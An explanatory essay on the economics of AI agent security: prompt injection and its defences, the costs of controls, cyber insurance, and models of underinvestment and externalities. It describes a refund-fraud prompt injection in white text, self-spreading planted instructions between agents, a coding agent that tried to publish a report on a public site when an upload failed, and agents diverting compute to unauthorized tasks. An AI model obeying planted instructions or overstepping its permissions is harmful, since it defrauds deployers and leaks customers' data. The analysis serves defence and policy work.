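# Why organizations underinvest in AI agent security, and whether insurance can correct it

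## AI agents, their security and how insurance works

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools with little or no human review of each step. Organizations use agents to answer customers, pay suppliers and change software. An agent that goes wrong can lose money, leak private records or break systems that other people depend on. Security controls make such failures less likely or less harmful, but they cost money, and many make an agent slower or less useful. An organization underinvests in these controls when it spends less than the amount that would minimize the total cost of security and failures to everyone affected. Some insurers and researchers see insurance as a partial remedy, because an insurer that pays for failures has a reason to want fewer of them.

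### From a wrong output to a loss

Current agents have a large language model at their core, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government security agencies, lists what surrounds the model: tools, outside data sources, memory and a planning process.

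Several companies are usually involved in building and running one agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, distinguishes the model provider, which trains the underlying model (OpenAI and Anthropic are examples), from the application developer, which builds a product on that model, and the deployer, which puts the product to use. The deployer's customers have the least say over how the agent works, but it often handles their data and money.

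Suppose an online retailer deploys a customer-service agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and addresses, and issues refunds. If the agent misreads a complaint, it can send money to the wrong card, whereas a chatbot without tools would produce only a bad reply, which an employee could correct.

A fraudster can bring that about deliberately. He writes an ordinary complaint and adds, in white text on a white background, that his account qualifies for a refund of its last ten orders, payable to a card he specifies. If the agent obeys, the retailer has suffered a prompt injection, in which text planted in what an agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the flaw is hard to remove. Databases once had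 a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by making them treat a user's input strictly as data. A language model has no such boundary, because it receives the retailer's instructions and the fraudster's message as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that developers may never fully fix the problem and should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

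Some recent models resist these attacks well. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. Three Claude models running with an automated safety check each faced 720 injection attempts, and none succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode, 5.83 percent succeeded. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who tuned them against the current ones might do better. Either way, the retailer's exposure depends heavily on which model its supplier chose and how it was set up.

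Excessive permissions let a failure spread further. If the retailer gave its agent access to the whole customer database and set no limit on refunds, because that was the quickest way to get it running, an attacker could use one successful message to take all the customer data and issue unlimited refunds. In a similar example from the agencies' guidance, an attacker compromises a scheduling add-on in a customer-support agent. The agent still relies on permissions granted at start-up, and the attacker moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows the programmer Simon Willison in singling out a combination of three powers, all of which the retailer's agent has: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside.

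Agents can also do harm without an attacker. If the retailer's agent is told to close complaints quickly, it might refund every doubtful claim, because a refund closes the complaint. In a real case at Anthropic, a coding agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public site, but an automated check stopped it.

### What the controls cost

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The retailer could restrict the agent to the record of the customer who is writing, and to refunds of $50 or less. These rules need almost no computing power, but staff must write them and keep them current, and someone must handle refunds above $50. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly describes sandboxes, which wall an agent off from the systems around it, as safe but needing configuration for each new capability.

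A second control separates untrusted content from the part of the system that chooses actions. In some designs, the agent must commit to a plan before it reads anything a stranger could have written. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) compared several defences of both kinds, including one of their own, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks.

| Defence | Method | Tasks completed when no one attacks | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
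|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | Checks each action against a privilege policy | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | Plans the tool calls before reading any results | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | Checks actions against a planned sequence and a list of constraints | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | Tracks where every piece of data came from | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
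| CapLite | Allows a change only if the user stated its recipient, amount or target | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

Model providers usually bill by the token, a fragment of text. CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent, so security need not raise the computing bill, but CapLite also completed less than half as many tasks. The study's percentages do not carry over to the strongest models. Thirteen of the 15 models tested were small, and the four rival defences have the agent's own model write the policy, plan or program that constrains it, which small models often do badly. A policy written by the retailer's engineers might block fewer legitimate refunds.

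Defences also slow agents down. On the same benchmark, *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports run times of 1.2 times normal for Progent and 7.3 times normal for DRIFT. *AttriGuard* (2026), which used larger models, reports that CaMeL and IPIGuard took ten to a hundred times as long as an undefended agent. A customer who now waits three seconds for a reply would wait between half a minute and five minutes. More computing power will not remove another limit. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, most defences cannot support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads along the way. Deciding whether a complaint deserves a refund is one such task.

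The retailer could instead have an employee approve risky actions. That adds wages and delays, and it works only while the employee pays attention. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Refusals fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company sells that check, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so the experiment may understate how careful people are at work. Those limitations don't explain the drop within sessions as easily. Users also reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of individual requests, which suggests that the retailer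 should reserve human approval for a few large refunds.

Dropping approvals is attractive because it may let programmers get more done. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, users of the automated check submit about 25 percent more code changes than other users, though this may be because keener programmers adopted it first.

Logging and testing prevent little by themselves, but without them the retailer cannot know how well its other controls work. A log should record the messages the agent read and the actions it took. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents produce very large, repetitive logs that are hard to extract useful information from. The main expense may therefore be the analysts who read them. Testing includes red teaming, in which hired attackers try to break the system. The agencies caution that current evaluations only partly capture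 real conditions and can give different results after small changes in wording. A retailer that tests only once, before launch, learns little about how the agent will behave after the next model update.

### How insurance works

Controls leave some risk, and a company can pay an insurer to take part of it. Suppose that 1,000 retailers each face a 1 percent chance per year of losing $2 million through their agents. Each retailer's expected loss is $20,000 a year, but in any year it loses either nothing or $2 million. If one insurer covers all 1,000 and their losses are independent, it should expect ten claims a year, and between four and sixteen in about 96 years out of 100. Pooling cuts the uncertainty per retailer, measured as a standard deviation, from about $199,000 to about $6,300.

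Each retailer pays a premium, the price of the cover, which might be $30,000. The premium has to pay for the expected claims, the insurer's expenses and the capital the insurer holds against bad years. The loss ratio is claims costs divided by premiums earned, which is two thirds in this example.

The calculation assumes that the retailers' losses are independent. If all 1,000 retailers run their agents on the same model, and one flaw in it could hit them all in the same week, the expected loss is still $20,000 each, but the insurer now faces a 1 percent chance of owing $2 billion against $30 million in premiums. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and they pass some of it on by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Leung and colleagues list independence among six conditions for an insurable risk. The others are that losses happen by chance, the insurer can estimate them,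 the possible loss is limited, the premium suits both sides, and policyholders do not bring losses on themselves.

A policy rarely covers every loss in full. The deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays first, and the policy limit is the most that the insurer will pay. With a $100,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, the retailer would bear half of a $2 million loss. An exclusion is a stated kind of loss that the policy does not cover. Some insurers now exclude losses from AI, while many older policies have no wording about them. First-party cover pays for the retailer's own losses, such as the cost of investigating a breach and the sales it misses while its systems are down. Third-party cover pays when others, such as customers whose addresses leaked, hold the retailer liable.

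Insurance also weakens the incentive to take care, which economists call moral hazard. Once covered, the retailer might allow refunds of up to $500 without approval, instead of $50, because the insurer would cover most of the loss if something went wrong. The deductible is one defence against this.

Adverse selection arises earlier, when companies decide whether to buy. Suppose half of the 1,000 retailers are careful, with a 0.5 percent chance of the loss, and half are careless, with a 1.5 percent chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge every retailer for the average expected loss of $20,000. Careful retailers expect to lose only $10,000, so some of them will decline. If they all do, only careless retailers remain, and the insurer's expected cost per policy rises to $30,000. An insurer that could observe the difference would charge careless retailers more, giving them a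 reason to improve.

### The cyber insurance market

Cyber insurance is the nearest existing product. It covers data breaches, ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), network outages, some regulatory fines and the cost of responding to an incident. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, describe how insurers also set minimum security standards, send alerts about new weaknesses and pay for experts after an attack. They cite data from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom in which payouts covered close to 70 percent of incident costs for small and medium-sized policyholders. They also report that insurers still struggle to tell well-secured customers from badly secured ones, which allows adverse selection to cause harm.

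Worldwide cyber insurance premiums will reach $16.4 billion in 2026 and $17.1 billion in 2027, according to Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era*. North America accounts for $10.7 billion of the 2026 figure and Europe for $3.4 billion. Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) gives a similar market size, nearly $15 billion in 2025, but forecasts much faster growth, to about $28 billion by 2030. That would require growth of roughly 13 percent a year, compared with the 5 percent Swiss Re has measured since 2022. In the United States, premiums were $7.5 billion in 2025 and the loss ratio was 53 percent, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best reported in Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). Cyber insurance makes up well under 1 percent of all property and casualty premiums,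 which Allianz (2026) estimates at €2,320 billion in 2025.

Coverage also varies with company size. Swiss Re estimates that 60 to 70 percent of large corporations have cyber insurance, compared with 10 to 20 percent of small and medium-sized firms and 5 to 10 percent of the very smallest. Large American companies buy about $120 million of coverage on average, and about ten losses a year over the past five years would have exceeded that amount. If the retailer in the example is a small business, it probably has no cyber policy, so an insurer cannot influence its security.

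Left to itself, the retailer may spend too little on securing its agent. It will compare the price of each control with the losses it expects to bear. Customers whose records leak bear losses too, but the retailer will count these only if the law makes it pay and it has the money to do so. It may also misjudge how likely its agent is to fail, because it has little experience with such failures. To raise this spending, an insurer would have to find out which controls the retailer uses, estimate how far each one reduces losses, set the premium accordingly, and check during the year that nobody has switched them off. The insurer would also have to remain able to pay if one flaw in a popular model affected thousands of its policyholders at once.

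## Models of what one organization should spend

The standard starting point for security budgets is Gordon and Loeb's model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). It calculates how much a company should spend to protect one set of information, counting only the company's own losses.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company buys no further security. The potential loss, L, is the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. The company spends z dollars on top of the security it already has, and S(z,v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending. When z is zero, S equals v. Each further dollar lowers S by less than the dollar before it, and no finite amount brings S to zero.

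The company wants the lowest total cost, so it chooses the z that minimizes

z + S(z,v) × L,

which is the security bill plus the losses it still expects. One more dollar of z adds a dollar to the bill and reduces expected losses by −(∂S/∂z) × L, where ∂S/∂z is the (negative) rate at which S changes with spending. The total stops falling where

−(∂S/∂z) × L = 1.

A company should increase its security spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. If even the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss, the company should spend nothing.

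To get numbers out of this, one needs a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb tried two:

- S = v/(αz+1)^β
- S = v^(αz+1)

Here α, which is above zero, and β, which is at least 1, measure how productive the spending is.

Suppose someone is certain to attack the retailer's agent this year. The attack has a 20 percent chance of success (v = 0.2), and success would cost the retailer $5 million (L), so without new security the retailer expects to lose $1 million. S follows the first formula with β = 1 and α = 0.00001 per dollar, so the first $100,000 of spending halves the risk. These figures are illustrative and harsher than those used earlier to explain insurance. The condition above becomes αvL/(αz+1)² = 1, which gives z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α, or about $216,000.

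| Spending | Chance of a successful attack | Expected loss | Total cost | Loss prevented by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $10.00 |
| $100,000 | 10% | $500,000 | $600,000 | $2.50 |
| $216,000 | 6.3% | $316,000 | $532,000 | $1.00 |
| $400,000 | 4% | $200,000 | $600,000 | $0.40 |
| $900,000 | 2% | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $0.10 |

The retailer should stop at $216,000, even though that leaves a 6.3 percent chance of losing $5 million. If it spent $900,000, it would be no better off on average than if it had bought nothing. If 1,000 such retailers each spent the right amount, about 63 of them would still suffer a $5 million failure every year, and anyone reading the news would probably think the industry careless. Frequent failures therefore don't prove underinvestment. Proving it would require showing that another dollar of security would have prevented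 more than a dollar of loss, including losses to customers, which the retailer leaves out of its calculation.

Gordon and Loeb assume that the company cares only about average cost. A retailer has reason to spend more than $216,000 if a $5 million loss would badly damage it. Gordon and Loeb say the model is not meant for catastrophic losses.

Under the second formula, with the same v, L and α, the retailer should spend about $173,000, which lowers its risk to 1.2 percent. But if v is 0.99, the first dollar prevents only about 50 cents of loss, so the best security budget is zero, even though the expected loss is nearly $5 million. Gordon and Loeb concluded that a company may do best to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information, because the most vulnerable can cost too much to protect. The sensible response to an agent that vulnerable is surely to take away its access or switch it off,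 but their model doesn't include that option.

### The 37 percent ceiling

Gordon and Loeb proved that, under both formulas, the best budget is always below 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL. With the first formula and β = 1, the ceiling is 25 percent. The retailer's $216,000 is 21.6 percent of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37 percent ceiling holds for every S that meets their assumptions.

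*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) proved that the best budget is at most 1/e of the original expected loss vL whenever S is log-convex in z, which means that no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Let z be the best budget and R the expected loss that remains after spending it. The last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss, so it removes a fraction 1/R of what remains. Earlier dollars removed at least that fraction, so vL must be at least R × e^(z/R). Therefore z/(vL) is at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R), and u × e^(−u) never exceeds 1/e.

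With other shapes of S, the best budget can exceed 37 percent of the expected loss. Suppose spending $1 million would remove the retailer's risk completely, and spending z leaves a risk of 0.2 × (1 − z/$1,000,000)². Each dollar still removes less risk than the one before, but it removes a growing share of what is left. The best budget is now $500,000, half of the expected loss. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, used functions of this kind to show that the best budget can approach 50 percent under Gordon and Loeb's own assumptions, and 100 percent without a technical condition on the smoothness of S. Willemson also saw no reason to assume that either of the original formulas describes a real threat. A later article on the model, *Investing in Cybersecurity*, accepts that the 37 percent rule does not always hold.

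The ceiling also depends on there being no fixed costs, as Gordon and Loeb point out, but securing an agent can involve them. For example, a retailer that wants to separate untrusted messages from the part of the system that chooses actions may have to redesign the agent before it gets any protection.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless turns the ceiling into a budget rule for controlling agents, under which spending more than about a third of the expected harm counts as over-insuring. The rule is too strict. Nobody has shown that controls on agents have the shape of S that the rule requires, and a company that followed it could reject a redesign that would pay for itself.

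### How well the inputs fit AI agents

The retailer does not know v. Even if a model withstands 720 test injections, as the Claude models did, the true success rate of attacks on it could be 0.4 percent per attempt, and at that rate at least one of 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. To estimate v from a test result, the retailer would also need to know how many people will attack and how persistent they will be.

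An organization knows even less about S. *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods, 2019) considers how large a randomized trial would have to be to show that a security product halves the number of attacks. Romanosky had found that in most industries fewer than 0.3 percent of companies have an incident in a given year, so the trial would need more than 8,600 organizations. If the product protected an AI agent, the model underneath the agent would probably have changed by the time the trial finished.

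Ignorance of v can push spending up as well as down, though. If the retailer believes that v is 0.05 when it is 0.2, it spends $58,000, and its total cost is $158,000 above the minimum. If it believes that v is 0.8, it spends $532,000, and its total cost is above the minimum by the same amount. Predicting underinvestment therefore requires a reason why companies would tend to underestimate v.

L is easier to estimate, because the retailer partly chooses it. A cap on refunds limits what an attacker can take, and it still works after a change of model because it sits outside the model. Protection that depends on the model's own behaviour may not last. If an update every six months made all the retailer's protection useless and it had to buy again, its best yearly spending would rise only from $216,000 to $247,000, while its expected yearly losses would rise from $316,000 to $447,000. A rational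 retailer would accept this greater risk because protection is worth less when it doesn't last as long.

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove that testing and repair will eventually block every attack on a fixed, finite list if testers always have some chance of finding each remaining attack, repairs work, and later updates preserve them. Further training of a model can undo repairs, however, and the list grows as models accept longer inputs. If it grows without end, the defender may eventually block each attack but have at least one still open at any given time.

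Attackers also adapt, whereas Gordon and Loeb hold the threat fixed. Majumdar and Chavan model this adaptation as a game. The defender first commits to a rate of finding flaws and a rate of repairing break-ins, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. Once the product of the two rates reaches a threshold, searching is no longer worthwhile and the attacker gives up. The threshold is higher when the prize is larger or searching costs less. Below the threshold, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − √(product/threshold). A defender at a quarter of the threshold therefore faces a 50 percent chance of a break-in, and could bring it to zero by doubling both rates. Whether the defender should go that far depends on the cost of finding flaws. If the cost is high, the best choice is to add no protection; if it is moderate, to add some and accept continuing attacks; and if it is low, to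 deter the attacker completely.

Their formulas also allow budgets far above 37 percent of the expected loss. For example, a retailer at a quarter of the threshold might expect to lose $500,000 but be able to deter attackers completely by spending $375,000 to find flaws faster. Its best choice is to spend that amount, which is 75 percent of the expected loss. This result is theoretical and uses simulated numbers, with no data on real attackers, but it is another reason to distrust the 37 percent ceiling where attackers choose their targets.

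Gordon and Loeb recognized that security can make information less useful. Their example is a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which is perfectly secure but inaccessible. They left this loss of usefulness out of their model. Most tested defences reduced the number of tasks agents completed, which suggests that the loss can be large for agents. Suppose each dollar of controls also costs the retailer 50 cents in staff time because the agent refuses some legitimate refunds. The best security budget falls from $216,000 to $158,000, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 7.7 percent. An outsider who saw only the budget might wrongly call the retailer negligent.

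A company can also respond to risk by limiting how widely it uses AI agents. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) extends the Gordon-Loeb approach so that the company chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security together. Choi assumes that companies give more capable systems more access because their controls have not caught up. When breaches are costly enough, more capable AI can lead a company to deploy less of it. With Choi's measures of loss severity and organizational readiness both set at 2, doubling the AI's capability from 1 to 2 cuts the best level of deployment from 1.17 to 1.00, while security spending roughly doubles, from 0.49 to 1.00. As capability increases beyond 2, deployment rises again.

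The effect disappears if the company can limit each agent to the access its task requires. But rebuilding access controls gets steeply more expensive the further it goes, so Choi finds that a company may sensibly leave some excess access in place, and calls this "rational security debt." Choi's result also makes security budgets harder to compare. A retailer that lets its agent answer questions but not issue refunds reduces its risk considerably, but the restriction doesn't appear as security spending.

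### When waiting pays

The Gordon-Loeb model covers a single period, so the company decides once. In practice, the retailer can often wait and learn more. Suppose a control costs $150,000 and there is an even chance that attackers will target the weakness it fixes. If they do, the control saves $400,000 over the year; if not, it saves nothing. Buying now gains the retailer $50,000 on average. If it waits three months to find out whether attackers will target the weakness, it loses a quarter of the possible savings but buys the control only if it is useful. It then has an even chance of gaining $150,000 ($300,000 in savings minus the $150,000 cost), or $75,000 on average, so waiting is better even though buying now is also profitable on average.

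Gordon told a subcommittee of the US Congress that companies often do best to defer certain security investments because the benefits are so hard to estimate, citing a 2003 study he wrote with Loeb and Lucyshyn (*Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, Gordon, 2007). *Optimal Timing of Information Security Investment* (Tatsumi and Goto, 2010) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to the question of when to invest.

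Böhme and Moore (2010) developed the argument in more detail. In their model, a company faces 25 possible attacks and can buy a defence against each. The company has only a rough idea of which attacks are cheapest to carry out, but the attacker knows and always uses the cheapest undefended one, if it is profitable. With moderate uncertainty, a company that must choose all its defences at the start buys 12 and suffers attacks in 2.4 percent of rounds. A company that can add defences later starts with 9 and suffers attacks in 6.1 percent of rounds, but earns a return of 52.8 percent on its security spending, compared with 31.2 percent for the first company. At the highest level of uncertainty they report, the first company buys no defences, while the second starts with 3 and suffers attacks in about a third of rounds.

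By this account, an organization has to suffer some successful attacks to find out where to spend. Rubinstein, Sundararajan and colleagues (2009) likewise found that defenders who react to attacks can do about as well as those who plan ahead, provided they learn from all past attacks and don't overreact to the latest one.

How far this excuses companies that deploy agents depends on how much they lose in the first failure. Böhme and Moore set the loss from an attack at $25,000 on an asset worth $1 million. A retailer could absorb a few fraudulent refunds and learn from them, but it cannot take back a leaked customer database. To learn from an attack, the retailer also has to notice it, which requires good logs, and fix the weakness before someone uses it again. In the earlier example, if half of the possible savings fell in the first three months, the average gain from waiting would drop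 to $25,000 and the retailer should buy at once. Böhme and Moore count only the company's own costs, and they say that even if waiting suits the company, the public may still need protection from it.

The retailer can sometimes pay to learn about its weaknesses before anyone attacks. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) treats secure engineering before release as spending that reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. Red teaming an agent before launch should have a similar effect.

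### Managers' incentives

Companies do not always spend what is best for their owners. Gordon told the subcommittee that most executives would rather raise profits by increasing revenue than by cutting costs, because the stock market rewards growth. Security mostly reduces costs, so it is at a disadvantage when it competes with a new product for money. A company can show in its next quarterly report that an agent handles twice as many complaints, but the savings from security are hard to demonstrate because nobody observes the losses that a control prevented.

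A manager's short horizon would make this worse. Suppose the manager who sets the retailer's security budget expects to move on soon, and only half of the expected losses would come to light before then. If she minimizes the costs that will count against her, she spends $124,000 instead of $216,000. The chance of a successful attack rises from 6.3 to 8.9 percent, and the company's total cost rises by about $38,000. This is underinvestment even by the company's own accounting, unlike a sensible decision to wait. But the evidence for this effect is thin. Gordon did not estimate how much such preferences reduce security spending, and he and Loeb had listed conflicts between senior managers and security chiefs among their model's omissions.

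## Models of losses that fall on others

A retailer that knows every number in the Gordon-Loeb model and has managers who serve its owners faithfully can still spend too little on security, because some of the harm from a failure falls on people it doesn't have to compensate. Economists call this harm an externality. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that trouble is likely when the party that can protect a system is not the one that suffers if it fails. His main example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, which led to widespread fraud.

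American banks spent less on security than British banks but had less fraud, so comparing budgets alone would have made the British banks look safer. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) suggests that British bank staff stopped trying because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. So when losses fall on the wrong party, a company may waste its security budget as well as set it too low. Most of the models below assume that companies spend their money well, so they capture only underspending.

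Anderson also repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer owners might pay $100 for software that protects their own machines, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft.

### Adding customers' losses to the budget

In 2015, Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou added external losses to the Gordon-Loeb model. In this model, a company spends z on security, and S(z,v) is the probability of a successful attack given its vulnerability v. If an attack costs the company L and other people E, the company minimizes z + S(z,v) × L, but the total expected cost to everyone is z + S(z,v) × (L + E). At the spending level the company chooses, spending slightly more would reduce its own expected losses by about as much as it spends. It would also reduce other people's expected losses, so the total cost would fall.

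Suppose the attack that costs the retailer $5 million also costs its customers $5 million, through stolen card details and identity fraud.

| | Retailer's choice | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $216,000 | $347,000 |
| Chance of a successful attack | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| Retailer's expected loss | $316,000 | $224,000 |
| Customers' expected loss | $316,000 | $224,000 |
| Total cost | $849,000 | $794,000 |

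The retailer's choice costs society about $54,000 more than the best choice. Spending the extra $131,000 would leave the retailer $38,000 worse off and its customers $93,000 better off.

The waste in this example is only about 7 percent of the total cost, but it grows faster than the external loss. If customers stood to lose $45 million instead of $5 million, the best amount to spend would be $900,000. The retailer would still spend $216,000, which would cost society about $1.5 million more than necessary. The argument for intervening is therefore much stronger for an agent that holds other people's medical records than for one that mostly puts its owner's money at risk.

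### When one company's agent can infect another's

Companies increasingly let their agents exchange messages with agents they do not control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a compromise can spread from one organization's agents to another's by a route the second organization can neither see nor control. In the worst case, an attacker plants instructions that tell each agent that reads them to pass them on.

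*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) analyses this kind of problem using airlines. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but it usually has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and Heathrow without being inspected at either airport.

For agents, take a retailer and a delivery company whose agents coordinate shipments. Each firm can buy protection at a cost of c. An unprotected firm has a 10 percent chance of a direct breach that costs it $1 million, and a 20 percent chance of passing on an attack that costs its partner $1 million. Protection removes both of these risks but does not stop attacks that arrive from the partner. Kunreuther and Heal also assume that a second breach does no further damage, so if neither firm invests, each expects to lose $100,000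 directly and 0.9 × $200,000 through its partner, or $280,000 in all. Each firm's expected cost is:

| | Partner invests | Partner does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | c | c + $200,000 |
| Firm does not invest | $100,000 | $280,000 |

Protection is worth $100,000 to a firm whose partner is protected, but only $80,000 to a firm whose partner is not, because the partner may cause the same loss anyway. If protection costs $90,000, each firm will invest only if it expects the other to. They may both invest and pay $90,000 each, or both decline and face an expected loss of $280,000 each. In either case, neither firm would gain by changing its decision alone. If protection costs $150,000, neither firm will invest, whatever the other does, although each would save $130,000 if both did.

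At $90,000, the firms only need to reassure each other, which a credible announcement might do. At $150,000, each firm would gain by breaking a promise, so they need an enforceable contract, a fine or a liability rule.

In Kunreuther and Heal's model for computer networks, the chance of passing on an infection cannot exceed the chance of being infected, because a virus can spread only from a machine it has already infected. Agents may be different, because a firm's agent can relay an attack without the firm losing anything. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) points out that a hijacked agent can carry out an attacker's instructions and still complete its legitimate task, so there may be no visible sign of the attack.

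The incentive to invest also depends on how many firms are connected. On a computer network of n firms where none of the others is protected, a firm will pay at most pL(1−q)^(n−1) for protection. Here p is the chance of a direct breach, q is the chance that any one unprotected firm infects it, and L is the loss. With the figures above, that limit is $80,000 for two firms, about $13,400 for ten and about $1,400 for twenty. For airlines, the limit stays near $80,000 regardless of their number, because a bomb explodes only once, whereas a virus can copy itself to every machine. Planted instructions that tell agents to repeat them spread like the virus. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the same externality in a theorem that predicts underinvestment by financial firms that use agents.

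Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for agents. The first is that a second breach does no further damage. This is roughly true of a stolen customer database, but each fraudulent refund adds to the loss. When losses add up, protection is worth $100,000 to a firm whatever its partner does, so both firms will invest if it costs $90,000. If it costs $150,000, neither will invest, which is still the same result as before.

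The other assumption is that protection does nothing against attacks from partners. Kunreuther and Heal mention that one airline, El Al, did screen transferred bags, and a retailer can similarly treat every message from a partner's agent as untrusted. If $150,000 bought protection against both direct attacks and attacks from partners, a firm with an unprotected partner would invest to avoid an expected loss of $280,000, while a firm with a protected partner would accept an expected loss of $100,000 instead. One firm would therefore invest and the other would free-ride, at a combined cost of $250,000, compared with $300,000 if both invested. Whether connected firms underinvest thus depends partly on which controls are available to them.

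Agents can also harm other companies when no attacker is involved. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners who delegate computing capacity to agents, which divert some of it to an unauthorized task. As the agents divert more, a loss that reduces every firm's income becomes more likely. The risk of this loss lowers the reward for useful work relative to the score that guides the agents, so they divert even more.

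### Weakest links and free riders

In Kunreuther and Heal's model, each firm either invests in security or doesn't. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) let each party choose how much effort to make and examined how the result depends on the way those efforts combine.

In a simple example, two retailers have agents that use the same payment tool. A successful attack on the tool would cost the larger retailer $5 million and the smaller one $2 million, and spending reduces the risk according to the same formula as before. If the retailers spend the money on finding and fixing flaws in the tool, each fix protects both of them, so the risk depends on their total spending. The larger retailer's own losses justify a total of $216,000, and the smaller one's justify $100,000. The larger therefore pays the whole $216,000 and the smaller pays nothing. The best total for the two together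 is $274,000.

Now suppose each retailer holds a key that gives access to the whole tool, and an attacker will steal whichever key has less protection. The smaller retailer will spend at most $100,000 on protecting its key. Anything the larger spends beyond that is wasted, so it also spends $100,000, and the chance of a successful attack is 10 percent. Their combined costs would be lowest if each spent about $165,000, which would reduce that chance to 7.6 percent. This would leave the smaller retailer about $16,000 worse off and the larger about $57,000 better off, so the larger could profitably subsidize the smaller one's security.

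Anderson and Moore, citing Varian's analysis, report that adding participants makes a system more reliable when reliability depends on everyone's total effort, and less reliable when it depends on the weakest link. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers but fewer, more competent programmers. The same reasoning suggests that companies sharing an agent tool should welcome anyone willing to test it but be strict about who gets access. Sharing also carries another risk, described in *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in systems with several agents: an attack through one user's agent can degrade service for everyone else.

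### What the model provider leaves to deployers

The model provider largely determines how well a model resists planted instructions, and every company that deploys the model is exposed to its weaknesses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each deployer over a fee. The deployers add their own safety training and compete for customers. When the AI causes an accident, only the deployers bear the cost, so the provider profits from safety only if safer models earn it higher fees.

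The provider may underinvest because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. Suppose $1 million of extra training would save the deployers $1.5 million, and the provider expects to receive half of that saving in higher fees. It would recover only $750,000, so it does not do the training. Each deployer must then do separately what the provider could have done once.

Deployers, on the other hand, generally invest more than would maximize the industry's combined profits. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. It ignores this loss to its rivals when it decides how much to spend, so the externality raises spending.

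Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice. The model counts accidents only through the harm they do to deployers, in damaged reputations and regulatory penalties, so a customer's loss that doesn't also hurt the deployer has no effect on the result. It also assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, which is more plausible for chatbots than for agents whose defences block legitimate actions.

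Competition between providers can also delay security. Anderson describes software platforms racing to attract both users and the developers who write programs for them. Security makes those developers' work harder, so a platform still competing for market share has reason to postpone it. A company that wants developers to connect their tools to its agents has a similar incentive, since strict permission rules make each connection more work.

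### Buyers who cannot judge security

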